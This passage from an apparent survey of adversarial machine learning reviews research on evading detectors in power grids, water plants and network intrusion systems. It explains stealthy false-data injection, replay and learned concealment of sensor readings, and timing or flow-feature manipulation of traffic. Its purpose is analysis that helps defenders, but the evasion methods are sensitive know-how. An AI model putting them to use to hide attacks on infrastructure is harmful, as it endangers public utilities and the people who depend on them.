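where *T* is a sequence of alterations. The attacker can evade the detector if some perturbation δ in *F*(*z*) makes the score *s*(*x* + δ) fall below the alarm threshold *t*.

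Attacks on images usually replace *F*(*z*) with a simple limit, such as a change of at most ε to every pixel. For other objects, the feasible set can be one-sided, as it was for Biggio and colleagues, whose attacker could only add to PDF files. It can also consist of separate pieces. A pump, for example, is either on or off, so an attack that moves in small steps cannot get from one state to the other. A limit on the total size of the perturbation also matters less for software, according to Pierazzi and colleagues, because an attacker can often add a lot of harmless code to a malicious program without affecting what it does.

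Changing a real object also tends to alter features the attacker did not want to change, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Suppose an intruder has to send 10,000 bytes and would normally use 10 packets of 1,000 bytes each. The detector adds 0.001 to the score for every byte of average packet size and 0.03 for every packet (both weights are invented). Halving the average size lowers the score by 0.5, but the intruder then needs 20 packets, and the 10 extra packets add 0.3, so the score falls by only 0.2. If the score started 0.4 above the threshold, the attack would seem to work if the attacker considered only packet size, but the real traffic would still set off the alarm.

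Two theorems by Pierazzi and colleagues relate attacks on real objects to perturbations in feature space. The first is that an attack on the real object can succeed only if a successful perturbation also exists in feature space, within the limits that real conditions impose on the features. The second is that such a perturbation guarantees a real attack if the attacker knows how to produce every permitted change in the features. An experiment that edits features directly can therefore overstate the danger, but it will not miss a possible attack if it searches thoroughly and its limits on the features are no stricter than the real ones.

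These restrictions don't apply to an attacker who has broken into the computer that calculates the features, since they can replace *x* with any numbers. Someone with that much access might find it easier to switch off the detector.

### Pixels, meters, packets and friendships

Images are close to the ideal case for an attacker who can edit the file or the camera's output. This attacker can set any pixel to any value from 0 to 255 without changing its neighbours, so nearly every perturbation computed from a gradient is possible. An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign, by contrast, changes a whole patch of pixels at once, and the sticker has to work at different distances and angles and in different light.

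Meters are less independent because the quantities they measure depend on each other. Suppose two pipes feed a tank, each with its own meter, and a third meter records their combined flow. Raising one pipe's reading by 10 creates a mismatch of 10 unless the attacker also changes the total. Linear physical constraints like this one can force an attacker to compromise more devices.

The same dependence can help an attacker who understands it. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a detector expects a tank level of 60 cm and raises an alarm if the residual exceeds 5 cm. The attacker has raised the reading from 58 to 70 cm, so the residual is 10 cm. The attacker leaves that reading in place and alters a second sensor that the detector uses to predict the first. The prediction moves towards the false reading, the residual falls to 3 cm, and no alarm sounds. The change to the second sensor must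 not set off an alarm either, and if the first change is too large, there may be no suitable change to the second.

Wang and colleagues divide the attributes of network traffic into functional ones, which an attacker cannot change without breaking the connection or the attack, and non-functional ones, which the attacker can change. The functional attributes include a flow's protocol and duration, and the non-functional ones include its rate and number of acknowledgement packets. Changes to the non-functional attributes are still constrained. If the duration is fixed, for instance, the rate can change only if the amount of data changes too.

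To form a friendship on the platform, the other user has to accept a request. A new friendship also changes the features of both accounts and possibly those of their shared contacts. An attacker can avoid asking strangers by linking Sybil accounts, which are false identities controlled by one person or group, but this may create a cluster that stands out from ordinary friendships. How much this limits an attacker depends on which network features the filter uses.

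Constraints make evasion harder but don't rule it out. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of network-security data in which attacks designed for images produced infeasible examples. Both studies then introduced attacks that respected the constraints, one by handling known dependencies between features and the other by learning them from data. Pierazzi and colleagues produced working Android malware that evaded a leading detector. This took a few minutes per app on average, although their attacker had full knowledge of the model.

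### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Most of this research assumes an attacker who optimises perturbations mathematically. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for such attackers in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. The company's analysts review the pages the system is unsure about. There were about 9,000 such pages in July 2022 according to the conference slides, but 4,600 according to Vassilev and colleagues' account of the study.

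Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data, but Vassilev and colleagues report that 100 were adversarial examples, made with simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images rather than with optimisation. This is good evidence that attackers use simple methods, but weaker evidence that they don't use sophisticated ones. A strong attack would push a page well past the threshold, as Biggio and colleagues' method does, so the detector would accept the page with high confidence and it would not appear among the uncertain cases. An incident database has a similar gap, since it contains only failures that someone noticed and reported.

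Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam detection, where an attacker must get past several layers that mix trained models with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The system combines evidence from different layers and does not respond at once, so a spammer gets little useful feedback from a test message. An attack like Lowd and Meek's, which needs thousands of queries, would be much harder here.

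Another of their cases is a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied entirely on their own expertise. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so a real criminal might have preferred the third-placed team's quicker attack. Research rarely measures the time and effort an attacker needs. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

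Other work supports their scepticism. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, mostly from ATLAS, a catalogue run by the non-profit MITRE. It finds that many involved no malice or would not have served a real attacker's goals. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evading trained intrusion detectors is still impractical, especially when the models change over time. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, concludes that security incidents involving machine learning are less common than ordinary ones.

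Practitioners may not recognise every attack, though. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reports that most of the practitioners interviewed lacked the understanding needed to secure machine learning systems in production, but still found evidence of semi-automated fraud against those systems. Apruzzese and colleagues are also more cautious than their title, answering "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

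A trained classifier may be vulnerable even to an attacker who doesn't compute gradients, because simpler methods can work. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports an argument that the most practical attacks on intrusion detectors are blind perturbations, which require neither knowledge of the model nor any queries. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could replace the gradient with fuzzing, trying random changes and keeping the best. The gradient makes the search more efficient, but a patient attacker may not need it. The two papers lead to different priorities, because the first treats most defences against gradient attacks on intrusion detectors as not worth the effort, while the second implies that a weakness found with gradients could be open to simpler methods too.

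*Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) points out that an attacker can automate gradient attacks and produce adversarial examples on a large scale, provided that the changes to the features are possible in practice. Pierazzi and colleagues describe "adversarial-malware as a service" as a realistic threat. One specialist would write the tool, and customers could use it without understanding gradients.

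### Documented incidents

The clearest criminal cases involve identity checks. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face-recognition service used by several US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, submitted deepfakes or used pictures and videos of someone else to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. In a 2022 case, US prosecutors said a man in New Jersey used wigs to get fake driver's licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud. By contrast, the taxonomy's examples of evading commercial filters for malware and email come from researchers and did not lead to real-world attacks.

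*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* finds that the attacks in the ATLAS cases commonly start when the attacker discovers a way to query the model without limit. If that pattern holds, the city's platform is more exposed than its control centre. However, there is little evidence from after 2022, the year of the taxonomy's most recent real attacks. The 2026 paper on intrusion detectors repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade one, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others, not on a new search for incidents.

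For industrial systems, Wang and colleagues say real evasion incidents are still rare, partly because few such systems use trained models yet, so they use conventional attacks to show what access an attacker might gain. In Maroochy Shire, Australia, a former employee with a stolen radio sent unauthorised commands to 46 sewage pumping stations and released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage. The attackers who struck Ukraine's power grid in 2015 knew its operations well, which suggests they had spent a long time inside its networks. That much time would also let an attacker collect the data for a surrogate model.

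The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at Iranian nuclear facilities, comes closest to evasion. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while playing back recordings of normal operation to the monitoring systems. An anomaly detector trained to accept normal operation would probably have accepted the recordings if it received nothing else. It would have needed a measurement that the attackers did not control to detect the replay.

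## Evading detectors that read sensor measurements

Engineers checked sensor data for errors long before anyone trained a classifier on it. Meters drift and break, so a power grid's control centre checks their readings against each other using the physical laws that link them. An attacker who falsifies readings has to get past both this check and any trained detector.

### State estimation and the residual test

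Staff at a power grid's control centre need to know the voltage angle at each bus, a point where power lines meet. The angle is how far the bus's alternating voltage runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference bus. The power flowing along a line is roughly proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends, so state estimation can calculate the angles from meter readings of power. Staff use the result to decide, for example, whether a generator should produce more.

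The simplest version uses a linear model,

*z* = *Hx* + *e*,

where *z* lists the *m* meter readings, *x* the *n* unknown state variables and *e* the meter errors. The matrix *H* depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. There are usually more meters than unknowns, so the readings rarely fit any state exactly. The software picks the estimate *x̂* whose predicted readings *Hx̂* come closest to the real ones, giving more weight to more accurate meters. The gap that remains, *z* − *Hx̂*, is the residual. If its length exceeds a threshold τ, the software concludes that some readings are bad. A common remedy is to remove the reading that fits worst and estimate again.

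*ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the physical links between readings with three current meters, one on a cable and one on each of its two branches. The readings must satisfy *m*₁ = *m*₂ + *m*₃. Suppose the true currents are 100, 60 and 40 amperes, and an attacker raises the second reading to 69, so the readings no longer add up. If the meters are equally accurate, the best fit is 103, 66 and 37, which leaves a residual of (−3, 3, 3), and a test with a low enough threshold raises an alarm. The test cannot identify the altered reading, because all three readings differ from the fit by the same amount. But if the attacker also raises the first reading to 109, the residual returns to zero, and the control centre accepts a branch current that is 9 amperes too high.

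Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids*, showed that false data like this exist for linear grid models in general. Suppose the attacker adds a list of changes *a* to the readings, and *a* = *Hc* for some *c*. These are exactly the changes that a real shift of *c* in the grid's state would cause. The estimate moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*, and the residual becomes

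(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*,

the same as before, however large *c* is. The existing tests all relied on the assumption that bad readings produce large residuals, which is false for readings altered in this way. In the three-meter example, the unknowns are the two branch currents. Raising the first by 1 changes the readings by (1, 1, 0), and raising the second by 1 changes them by (1, 0, 1). These are the columns of *H*, and every change that leaves the residual alone is a combination of them.

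Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in a journal article of the same title, proved that an attacker who controls more than *m* − *n* meters can always find such false data, whichever meters they are, where *m* is the number of meters and *n* the number of unknowns. With three meters and two unknowns, any two meters are enough. An attacker who can choose which meters to control may need far fewer than this threshold. In simulations of five standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses, they found stealthy false data that required only four meters in each grid, although the largest grid has 1,122 meters. The voltage angle at a bus affects only the readings at that bus, on the lines connected to it, and at the buses on the other ends of those lines, so the attacker can use fewer meters by picking a bus with few connections.

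An attacker who cannot choose which meters to compromise needs many more of them. When the simulation picked meters at random, success became almost certain only once the attacker controlled about 40% of the meters in the 300-bus grid and 60% in the 118-bus grid. An attacker who wants to put a specific error into one particular angle also needs more meters. This took up to 27 meters in the largest grid, even when the other angles were allowed to change.

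The attacker also has to know *H*. Operators often change the grid's configuration, for maintenance and after faults, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Liu and colleagues add that experienced staff might notice something odd, and that the linear model becomes inaccurate in large grids, where the true equations are nonlinear. An attacker working from an old layout or a crude model would leave traces in the residual. The test might not detect small traces, because it has to tolerate ordinary meter error. Liu and colleagues also show how an attacker can exploit that tolerance to inject a limited error even when no perfectly hidden false data exist.

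### What a learned detector adds

Stealthy false data satisfy the physical law but may still describe a state the grid is rarely in. A classifier trained on both normal and falsified readings can learn to recognise such states. Researchers have also proposed protecting selected meters or installing devices that measure voltage angles directly. Li and colleagues say trained detectors are popular because they are accurate and need no extra hardware.

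How well such a detector resists attack depends on how much its score changes when the readings change in ways the physical constraint allows. For example, suppose a linear detector for the three meters has weights (0.5, −0.5, 0.3). A change of (1, 1, 0) moves its score by 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and a change of (1, 0, 1) moves it by 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. If some falsified readings score 0.4 above the alarm threshold, the attacker can lower the first and third by slightly more than 0.5 each, and neither the detector nor the residual test will raise an alarm. The attacker can also add any multiple of (1, 1, 0) without affecting either check.

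Neither permitted change alters the score of a detector with weights (1, −1, −1), so an attacker cannot change the score without breaking the rule that the branches add up to the total. But the score is *m*₁ − *m*₂ − *m*₃, the same mismatch that the residual test measures. The detector therefore catches no false data that the residual test would miss.

Any linear detector for these meters combines these two kinds of behaviour. Part of its weight vector repeats the physical check, and an attacker who obeys the physical law cannot exploit that part. The rest responds to changes that the law permits, which lets the detector notice stealthy false data but also lets the attacker evade it. With the weights (0.5, −0.5, 0.3), the most efficient permitted change is in the direction (1, −1, 2) or its opposite. It moves the score 85% as far as the best unconstrained change of the same size, so the law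 hardly hinders the attacker here, though it could hinder them much more with other weights. A neural network has no fixed weights of this kind, but its gradient at any input splits in the same way, so the reasoning also holds for small changes to its input.

### How ConAML searches for permitted changes

ConAML, short for constrained adversarial machine learning, automates the search for larger systems with neural-network detectors. Li and colleagues restrict the attacker in three ways:

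- The attacker cannot see the defender's model or the readings of sensors they have not compromised.
- The false readings must satisfy the physical constraints.
- The attacker must calculate them within one sampling period.

The attacker can train a surrogate model on data similar to the defender's and knows the linear constraints among the compromised sensors.

Let *M* be the list of all readings and Δ the list of changes. *C* marks the compromised sensors and *U* the others. The attacker tries to solve

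maximise *L*(*f*(*M* + Δ), *Y*), subject to ΦΔ_C = 0 and Δ_U = 0,

where *f* is the classifier, *Y* is the correct label and *L* is the loss. The matrix Φ contains the physical constraints. Since the original readings already satisfy these, the attacker only has to make sure that the changes don't upset the balance. For the three meters, Φ is (1, −1, −1).

At each small step, the search follows the gradient for some of the sensors and uses the constraints to calculate the changes to the rest. With three meters, it could follow the gradient for *m*₂ and *m*₃ and change *m*₁ by their sum. The result always satisfies the constraints, but the step is not generally the most efficient one permitted, and it can even move the detector's score the wrong way. With detector weights of (1, −0.5, 0), for instance, following the gradient means raising *m*₂. The constraint then raises *m*₁ by the same amount,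 and the score goes up instead of down. Li and colleagues call this a "best-effort" search. They rejected the standard alternative, projected gradient descent, because neural networks are not convex, although Biggio and colleagues had used a similar correction in attacks on neural networks.

In water pipes, the constraints on meter readings are often inequalities rather than exact sums. A downstream meter cannot show more flow than the one upstream, but it may show less if some water leaves in between. Under these constraints, the attacker's search follows the gradient until a step would break a limit, then tries a step parallel to that limit.

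The gradient also depends on readings that the attacker cannot see, so ConAML uses past readings from those sensors as guesses. It combines the captured readings with many sets of these past readings and adjusts one perturbation until the surrogate misclassifies a chosen share of the combinations. The idea comes from universal perturbations, which fool an image classifier on many different images. ConAML's perturbation is meant to work for many possible readings from the unseen sensors but only one set of captured readings, so the attacker calculates a new one for each new set.

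Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 39-bus grid with 46 power-flow readings. Half of the training data contained stealthy false data. The defender's neural network was 98.3% accurate and the attacker's surrogate 97.5%. The second test used normal readings from 25 sensors in SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working treatment plant built for research in Singapore. The defender's model was 97.2% accurate in this test and the surrogate 96.7%. The table shows the share of falsified readings that the defender's model still detected under attack.

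| What the attacker has | Grid: 10, 13 and 15 meters compromised | Water: 2, 5 and 7 flow meters compromised |
|---|---|---|
| The defender's model and all readings | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| A surrogate and all readings | 21.1%, 48.9%, 30.0% | 0%, 53.2%, 89.3% |
| The defender's model and only the compromised readings | 0%, 5.4%, 8.1% | 1.0%, 1.2%, 1.3% |
| A surrogate and only the compromised readings | 14.4%, 4.3%, 28.1% | 1.3%, 2.3%, 1.1% |

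The attacker with the least access (last row) still got most falsified readings past the detector. The calculation took 0.13 to 0.21 seconds for the grid, where a traditional control system samples every 2 to 4 seconds, and up to 0.45 seconds for the water plant.

Attackers who used a surrogate often did worse when they could see every reading than when they could see only some. This is probably because the search stops as soon as the surrogate makes a mistake, which leaves the readings only just across its decision boundary. A perturbation that has to work for many guesses at the unseen readings may go further, making it more likely to cross the defender's boundary too. Compromising more sensors did not reliably help either. Li and colleagues attribute this to the extra constraints, but an attacker who has compromised seven meters can always leave five of them unchanged. The pattern therefore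 reflects the search method and the particular test data, not an advantage to compromising fewer sensors.

The water results are weaker evidence than they look. Li and colleagues split one set of records at random between attacker and defender, so the attacker's surrogate model learned from data very similar to the defender's. They also made the anomalies by adding random noise to normal readings, rather than using recordings of attacks. The test therefore shows that an attacker can hide added noise from the detector, which may be much easier than hiding the effects of a real attack, such as an overflowing tank.

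Both tests measured the remaining harm by the overall size of the injected error, which does not show whether the error still serves the attacker's purpose. An attacker who wants one line to look overloaded might find that the adjustment needed to evade the detector also removes the apparent overload. Li (2021), in *Towards Secure Deep Neural Networks for Cyber-Physical Systems*, makes a related point about energy theft. Customers who falsify their own smart meters want the lowest possible total, regardless of how far the reported readings are from the true ones. The same dissertation extends ConAML to a third case, the detection of traffic incidents.

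### Concealing an attack on a water network

ConAML starts from falsified data that a classifier has learned to recognise. But an attacker may also need to hide real damage, such as a tank that is overflowing because they have tampered with a pump. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, studied this problem for detectors built on autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce their input. An autoencoder trained only on normal operation reproduces normal readings well and abnormal ones badly. The detector calculates the average squared error,

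(1/*n*) Σ (*r*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ)²,

where *r*ᵢ is a reading and *v*ᵢ is the network's reproduction of it. It raises an alarm if the average over a recent window exceeds a threshold, which its designers set so that 99.5% of the errors in the training data fall below it. The differences *r*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ are residuals, as in the grid, but here the predictions come from a learned model instead of a known matrix.

The experiments used two datasets. BATADAL is a simulated water network with 43 readings every 15 minutes and 14 attacks. WADI is a physical water-distribution testbed in Singapore, from which Erba and colleagues used 82 readings a second and 15 attacks over two days. They compared three ways of hiding an attack:

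- **Replay:** the attacker sends recordings of normal operation from the same time on an earlier day.
- **Iterative search:** a white-box attacker finds the reading with the largest error, tries other values from its normal range and repeats this until the average error falls below the threshold.
- **Learned concealment:** a black-box attacker trains an autoencoder on intercepted normal data, runs the abnormal readings through it and sends on the output, which looks more normal.

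The learned method needs no queries to the detector. It works because a useful detector has to learn how the plant normally behaves, and the attacker's autoencoder can learn the same thing from the plant's data.

Without concealment, the detector had a recall of 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI, so it already missed 40% and 32% of the time steps under attack. The table shows how much each method reduced recall, with BATADAL first and WADI second. A programmable logic controller is a small industrial computer that runs one part of a plant.

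| Sensors the attacker can alter | Replay | Iterative search | Learned concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 and 0.07 | 0.14 and 0.07 | 0.14 and 0.31 |
| Those connected to one controller | 0.36 and 0.64 | 0.34 and 0.12 | 0.34 and 0.36 |

Replaying old readings from every sensor worked very well and required no knowledge of the detector, much like Stuxnet's replay of recorded readings. Replaying only some sensors can make detection more likely, because their old readings may be inconsistent with current readings from the others. When Erba and colleagues gave the attacker a favourable choice of sensors on BATADAL, replay made detection more likely unless it covered at least 40 of the 43. They conclude that replay fails when it covers less than about 95% of the sensors, but some of their results don't fit that threshold. Replaying one controller's sensors reduced recall on BATADAL to 0.36,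 and on WADI replaying as few as three sensors could help the attacker.

The other two methods were more dependable when the attacker had limited access. The iterative search reduced WADI recall from 0.68 to 0.12 by altering only 4 of the 82 sensors. The learned method usually assumes that the attacker can read all the sensors, even if they can alter only some. When reading was also limited to one controller's sensors, recall rose to 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI, still well below its original level.

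The learned method also needed little data. With 5% of the normal records, or 16 hours for WADI, it reduced recall to 0.22 on BATADAL and 0.24 on WADI. With all the data, recall on WADI fell only to 0.31, so chance differences between trained models may matter more here than the amount of data. The method also evaded two detectors with different network designs, which suggests that changing the architecture alone would not protect an operator.

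Erba and colleagues then ran the detector on the live WADI plant and repeated five of the recorded anomalies by manipulating its equipment. The detector noticed four of the five when the readings were unaltered, but none when the readings were altered to hide the anomalies. The learned method took about 5 milliseconds to alter each set of readings, well within the 10 seconds between sets. The live test is better evidence than a test on stored data because the attacker could not see future readings. However, the attacker had access to all the sensors, and the researchers simulated the changes to the readings instead of intercepting them on the plant's network.

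Li and colleagues used the autoencoder method as a baseline for ConAML. All of its falsified grid readings got past the neural network, but more than 90% broke the physical constraints, so the residual test would have removed them. In the SWaT test, the defender's network detected 85% to 88% of the method's falsified readings. An autoencoder learns physical relationships only approximately, so its output may fail wherever the operator checks those relationships exactly. The comparison somewhat favours ConAML, because Erba and colleagues designed their method for detectors trained only on normal data, and Li and colleagues tested it on classifiers trained on examples of both classes.

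### When no physical law links the sensors

In many networks of cheap devices, the reports do not have to satisfy any equation. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning based Partial-model Attack in IoT*, simulated 20 devices that report to a fusion centre, which combines their data into a yes-or-no decision. The attacker controls some of the devices and knows the centre's past decisions, but does not know that the centre uses a support vector machine to make them. The attacker trains a neural network to predict each decision from the controlled devices' data, and alters that data when the prediction is uncertain. The rationale is that the other devices' data may also be ambiguous at those times, so a small alteration can change the decision.

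With 8 of the 20 devices, the attacker reversed the decision in 83% of the rounds in which it chose to act when the confidence threshold for attacking was 0.7, and in 72% when it was 0.75. The paper is inconsistent about whether the attacker acts above or below the threshold, though acting below it fits the stated strategy. Luo and colleagues drew all 10,000 samples from two bell-shaped distributions, one for each answer, and used the first 2,000 to train the attacker's model. Real devices would probably be harder to predict because, for example, nearby sensors often fail together in bad weather and their behaviour changes as they age.

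### Simulations and one much-used testbed

SWaT, the source of ConAML's water data, belongs to the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It produces about five gallons of treated water a minute in six stages, with 51 sensors and actuators. Its best-known dataset, from 2015, covers seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. Researchers were still using the dataset in 2025 because few operators publish recordings of attacks on a working plant.

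Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, generated 112,480 adversarial examples from the SWaT attack data. Their method needs white-box access to a neural network. It finds the features that most influence the network's classification and changes them step by step until the classification changes. They added the examples to 410,400 normal records, trained three types of tree-based classifier on the combined data and reported 95% accuracy in detecting attacks.

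That figure is less impressive than it sounds. Mustafa and colleagues describe the test records as unused in training, but they made the training examples by altering records from the same dataset, so both sets cover the same attacks on the same equipment. Of the 449,919 records in the attack data, 396,019 are normal, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 88% accurate. The method as they describe it also has no step that restores the physical relationship between readings, so real attackers may be unable to use some of the examples.

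The small number of recorded attacks is a problem. Umer, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems*, report that designing attacks by hand took a long time and that some had no effect on the plant. They searched the recordings of the original 36 attacks for recurring combinations and derived 117,960 possible attack patterns, then tried a selection on the plant. Of the first 15 they list, 11 disturbed its operation, one had no visible effect, and three described a state that the plant was already in. They did not test whether the attacks would evade a detector, but their results suggest that a generated attack may be harmless or part of normal operation, so the number of such attacks does not measure the danger to the plant.

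Simulations and testbeds can refute the claim that physical laws make sensor detectors safe, because one working counterexample is enough. They are much less useful for estimating how often an attack would succeed elsewhere. In the grid simulations, the same linear equations defined the readings, the residual test and the attack, so the false data were certain to pass the test. A real grid follows nonlinear equations, and the attacker's copy of its layout may be out of date.

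Umer and colleagues note that SWaT is much smaller than a city's plant. A larger plant might be harder to attack, because the attacker would have to compromise equipment at many sites and learn how it interacts. But it would also go through repairs, sensor replacements and seasonal changes in demand, and operators might allow for these by raising the alarm threshold, which would help an attacker. The existing experiments do not show which effect would be stronger.

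## Evading detectors that read network traffic and device software

Protocol rules limit an attacker on a network much as physical laws limit one who falsifies sensor readings. The attacker has to send real packets, and malicious software for a camera or a smart meter must still run. Many published attacks edited the detector's input features directly, without regard for these limits.

### From packets to flow features

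*NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical detector as a chain of three parts. A collector captures packets and groups them into flows, a feature extractor calculates statistics for each flow, and a trained model labels the flow normal or malicious. A flow is a series of packets with the same pair of addresses, pair of port numbers and transport protocol, such as TCP or UDP.

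Suppose a hijacked camera in the example city sends a server 10 packets of 500 bytes over 10 seconds, and the server sends back 8. The extractor records a duration of 10 seconds, 10 packets and 5,000 bytes sent, 8 packets received and an overall rate of 1.8 packets per second. An attack designed for images treats these as independent numbers, so it might lower the rate to 1.5 without changing the other values. No traffic can have that combination of values, because 18 packets in 10 seconds is 1.8 per second. To reach 1.5 with the same packets, the attacker has to stretch the flow to 12 seconds, which also lowers the rate in each direction and lengthens the average gap between packets.

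Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, sort common flow features by how much control an outside attacker has over them:

| Attacker's control | Features | What determines them |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Duration, packets sent, bytes sent | When the attacker sends packets, how many, and how much padding they contain |
| Indirect | Total packets, total bytes, packet rates | The directly controlled features and the server's replies |
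| None | Packets and bytes received, protocol, port numbers | The server, the protocol and the service under attack |

In practice the groups are less separate. For example, a server may acknowledge extra packets, so sending more of them can also change the number received. The attack's purpose also limits what the attacker can change, since a flood meant to overwhelm a server is less effective if slowed down. Depending on the attack, it can be right to treat duration as a feature the attacker cannot change, as Wang, Ko and colleagues did in their survey, or as one the attacker can change freely, as Debicha and colleagues did.

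### Success before and after a validity check

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, measured how often standard attacks produce impossible records. They trained a neural network with three hidden layers on NSL-KDD, a widely used set of labelled connection records, and ran seven attack algorithms on the malicious records. A filter then checked that each altered record had exactly one protocol, that its yes-or-no features were 0 or 1, and that its service and connection status were possible under that protocol. Up to 80.3% of the adversarial examples were invalid, depending on the algorithm. For most algorithms, enforcing validity reduced the neural network's measured vulnerability by 52% to 99.8%.

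They also tested the examples on seven other models. The table lists the "severity" for four of these, before and after the filter. Severity appears to be the percentage of examples the model misclassified. The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, which repeats similar steps, tend to change every feature. The saliency-map attack changes a few influential features, and the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works.

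| Target model | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent | Saliency map | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 36.1 → 1.6 | 53.8 → 1.7 | 36.3 → 25.6 | 35.8 → 25.6 |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 42.1 → 4.2 | 48.0 → 4.3 | 41.6 → 4.3 | 39.2 → 31.4 |
| Nearest neighbours (copies the labels of similar records) | 35.8 → 0.8 | 38.4 → 0.9 | 35.4 → 44.1 | 35.3 → 25.8 |
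| Convolutional neural network | 23.2 → 0.1 | 54.4 → 0.2 | 23.8 → 10.0 | 8.5 → 1.9 |

The two attacks that change the whole input almost stopped working, but the more selective ones still threatened several models. Restricting examples to valid inputs increased severity in only one of the 42 combinations of model and attack that Grini and colleagues report, so their results don't support their conclusion that the restriction often amplifies the examples' effect.

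As published, the filter keeps only TCP records, so it would reject valid UDP records and could overstate the share of invalid examples. It also accepts records without checking whether their durations, byte counts and rates agree with each other, so some of them may not match any real traffic.

Earlier experiments had no such check. Kumar and colleagues describe one by a different researcher named Wang. Its four white-box attacks could alter any feature, and they evaded a neural network of the same general type, also trained on NSL-KDD. Grini and colleagues' unfiltered results resemble Wang's, and their filtered results suggest that much of the apparent success in Wang's experiment would have depended on impossible records.

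But Kumar and colleagues also cite work by Sheatsley and colleagues, who found that network constraints do not make detectors significantly more robust. The two findings are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Grini and colleagues ran attacks that ignored the constraints and then discarded the invalid results, which cannot show how well an attacker would do by following the constraints from the start. Sheatsley and colleagues modified the saliency-map attack to take constraints into account during the search. However, *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that their constraints left out mathematical dependencies between features, such as the one between packets, duration and rate.

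### Attacks that follow the rules from the start

Debicha and colleagues' attack changes only a flow's duration, number of packets sent and number of bytes sent. It calculates the average of each feature across normal flows and moves the malicious flow's values towards those averages in up to ten steps of increasing size. At each step it tries all seven combinations of the three features and corrects any value outside the permitted range. It stops when a surrogate model classifies the flow as normal. The attack needs no gradient, so it also works on decision trees, whose output changes in jumps.

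They tested it on two datasets from laboratory networks of connected devices, Bot-IoT and ToN-IoT. The attacks included distributed denial of service, in which many machines overwhelm a server. XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees, detected all of the denial-of-service flows in Bot-IoT before the changes and 14% afterwards. In ToN-IoT its detection rate fell from 96% to 38%. For backdoor traffic, through which an intruder keeps secret access to a machine, detection fell from over 90% to under 10% for all four types of model tested. The average change in duration was about a second at most.

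*NetDiffuser* automatically selects the features that depend least on the others, then alters them with a diffusion model, a type of generative model, so that the flow still resembles real data. Its success rate was up to 29.93% higher than that of standard gradient attacks. However, an attacker may not be able to control features that are statistically independent in a dataset, and the method alters flow features rather than packets.

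In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) altered packet timestamps and recalculated the features from them. Their detector divided each flow into two-second windows and classified each window by its packet count, bytes, duration and the gaps between packets. Delaying a packet sent at 1.9 seconds by 0.15 seconds, for example, moves it from the first window to the second and changes the features of both. The attack moves a packet only if the shift needed is within the flow's normal variation and below a set limit. It requires no queries, surrogate model or recordings of normal traffic.

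With a limit of one second, evasion rates varied widely. In ToN-IoT, almost no windows from denial-of-service attacks, scanning or password guessing evaded detection, but 41% of ransomware windows got past a neural network and 6% got past a random forest. In DataSense, an industrial dataset from 2025, 85% to 96% of windows from distributed denial-of-service attacks evaded the three models. Some of these windows evaded detection because the evasion attack had emptied them, leaving the detector nothing to classify, so Ennaji and colleagues also calculated the success rate without them.

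These rates are per window, but an alarm on any one window could expose the whole attack. If the detector would otherwise flag five windows in a flow, and each had an independent 41% chance of evading it, all five would do so only about 1% of the time. With a 96% chance per window, all five would evade it about 82% of the time. These estimates are rough because real windows are not independent. Larger shifts are also easier to notice. On backdoor traffic, a check for unusual timing missed 92% of the altered traffic when shifts were limited to 0.1 seconds, but only 34% when the limit was one second.

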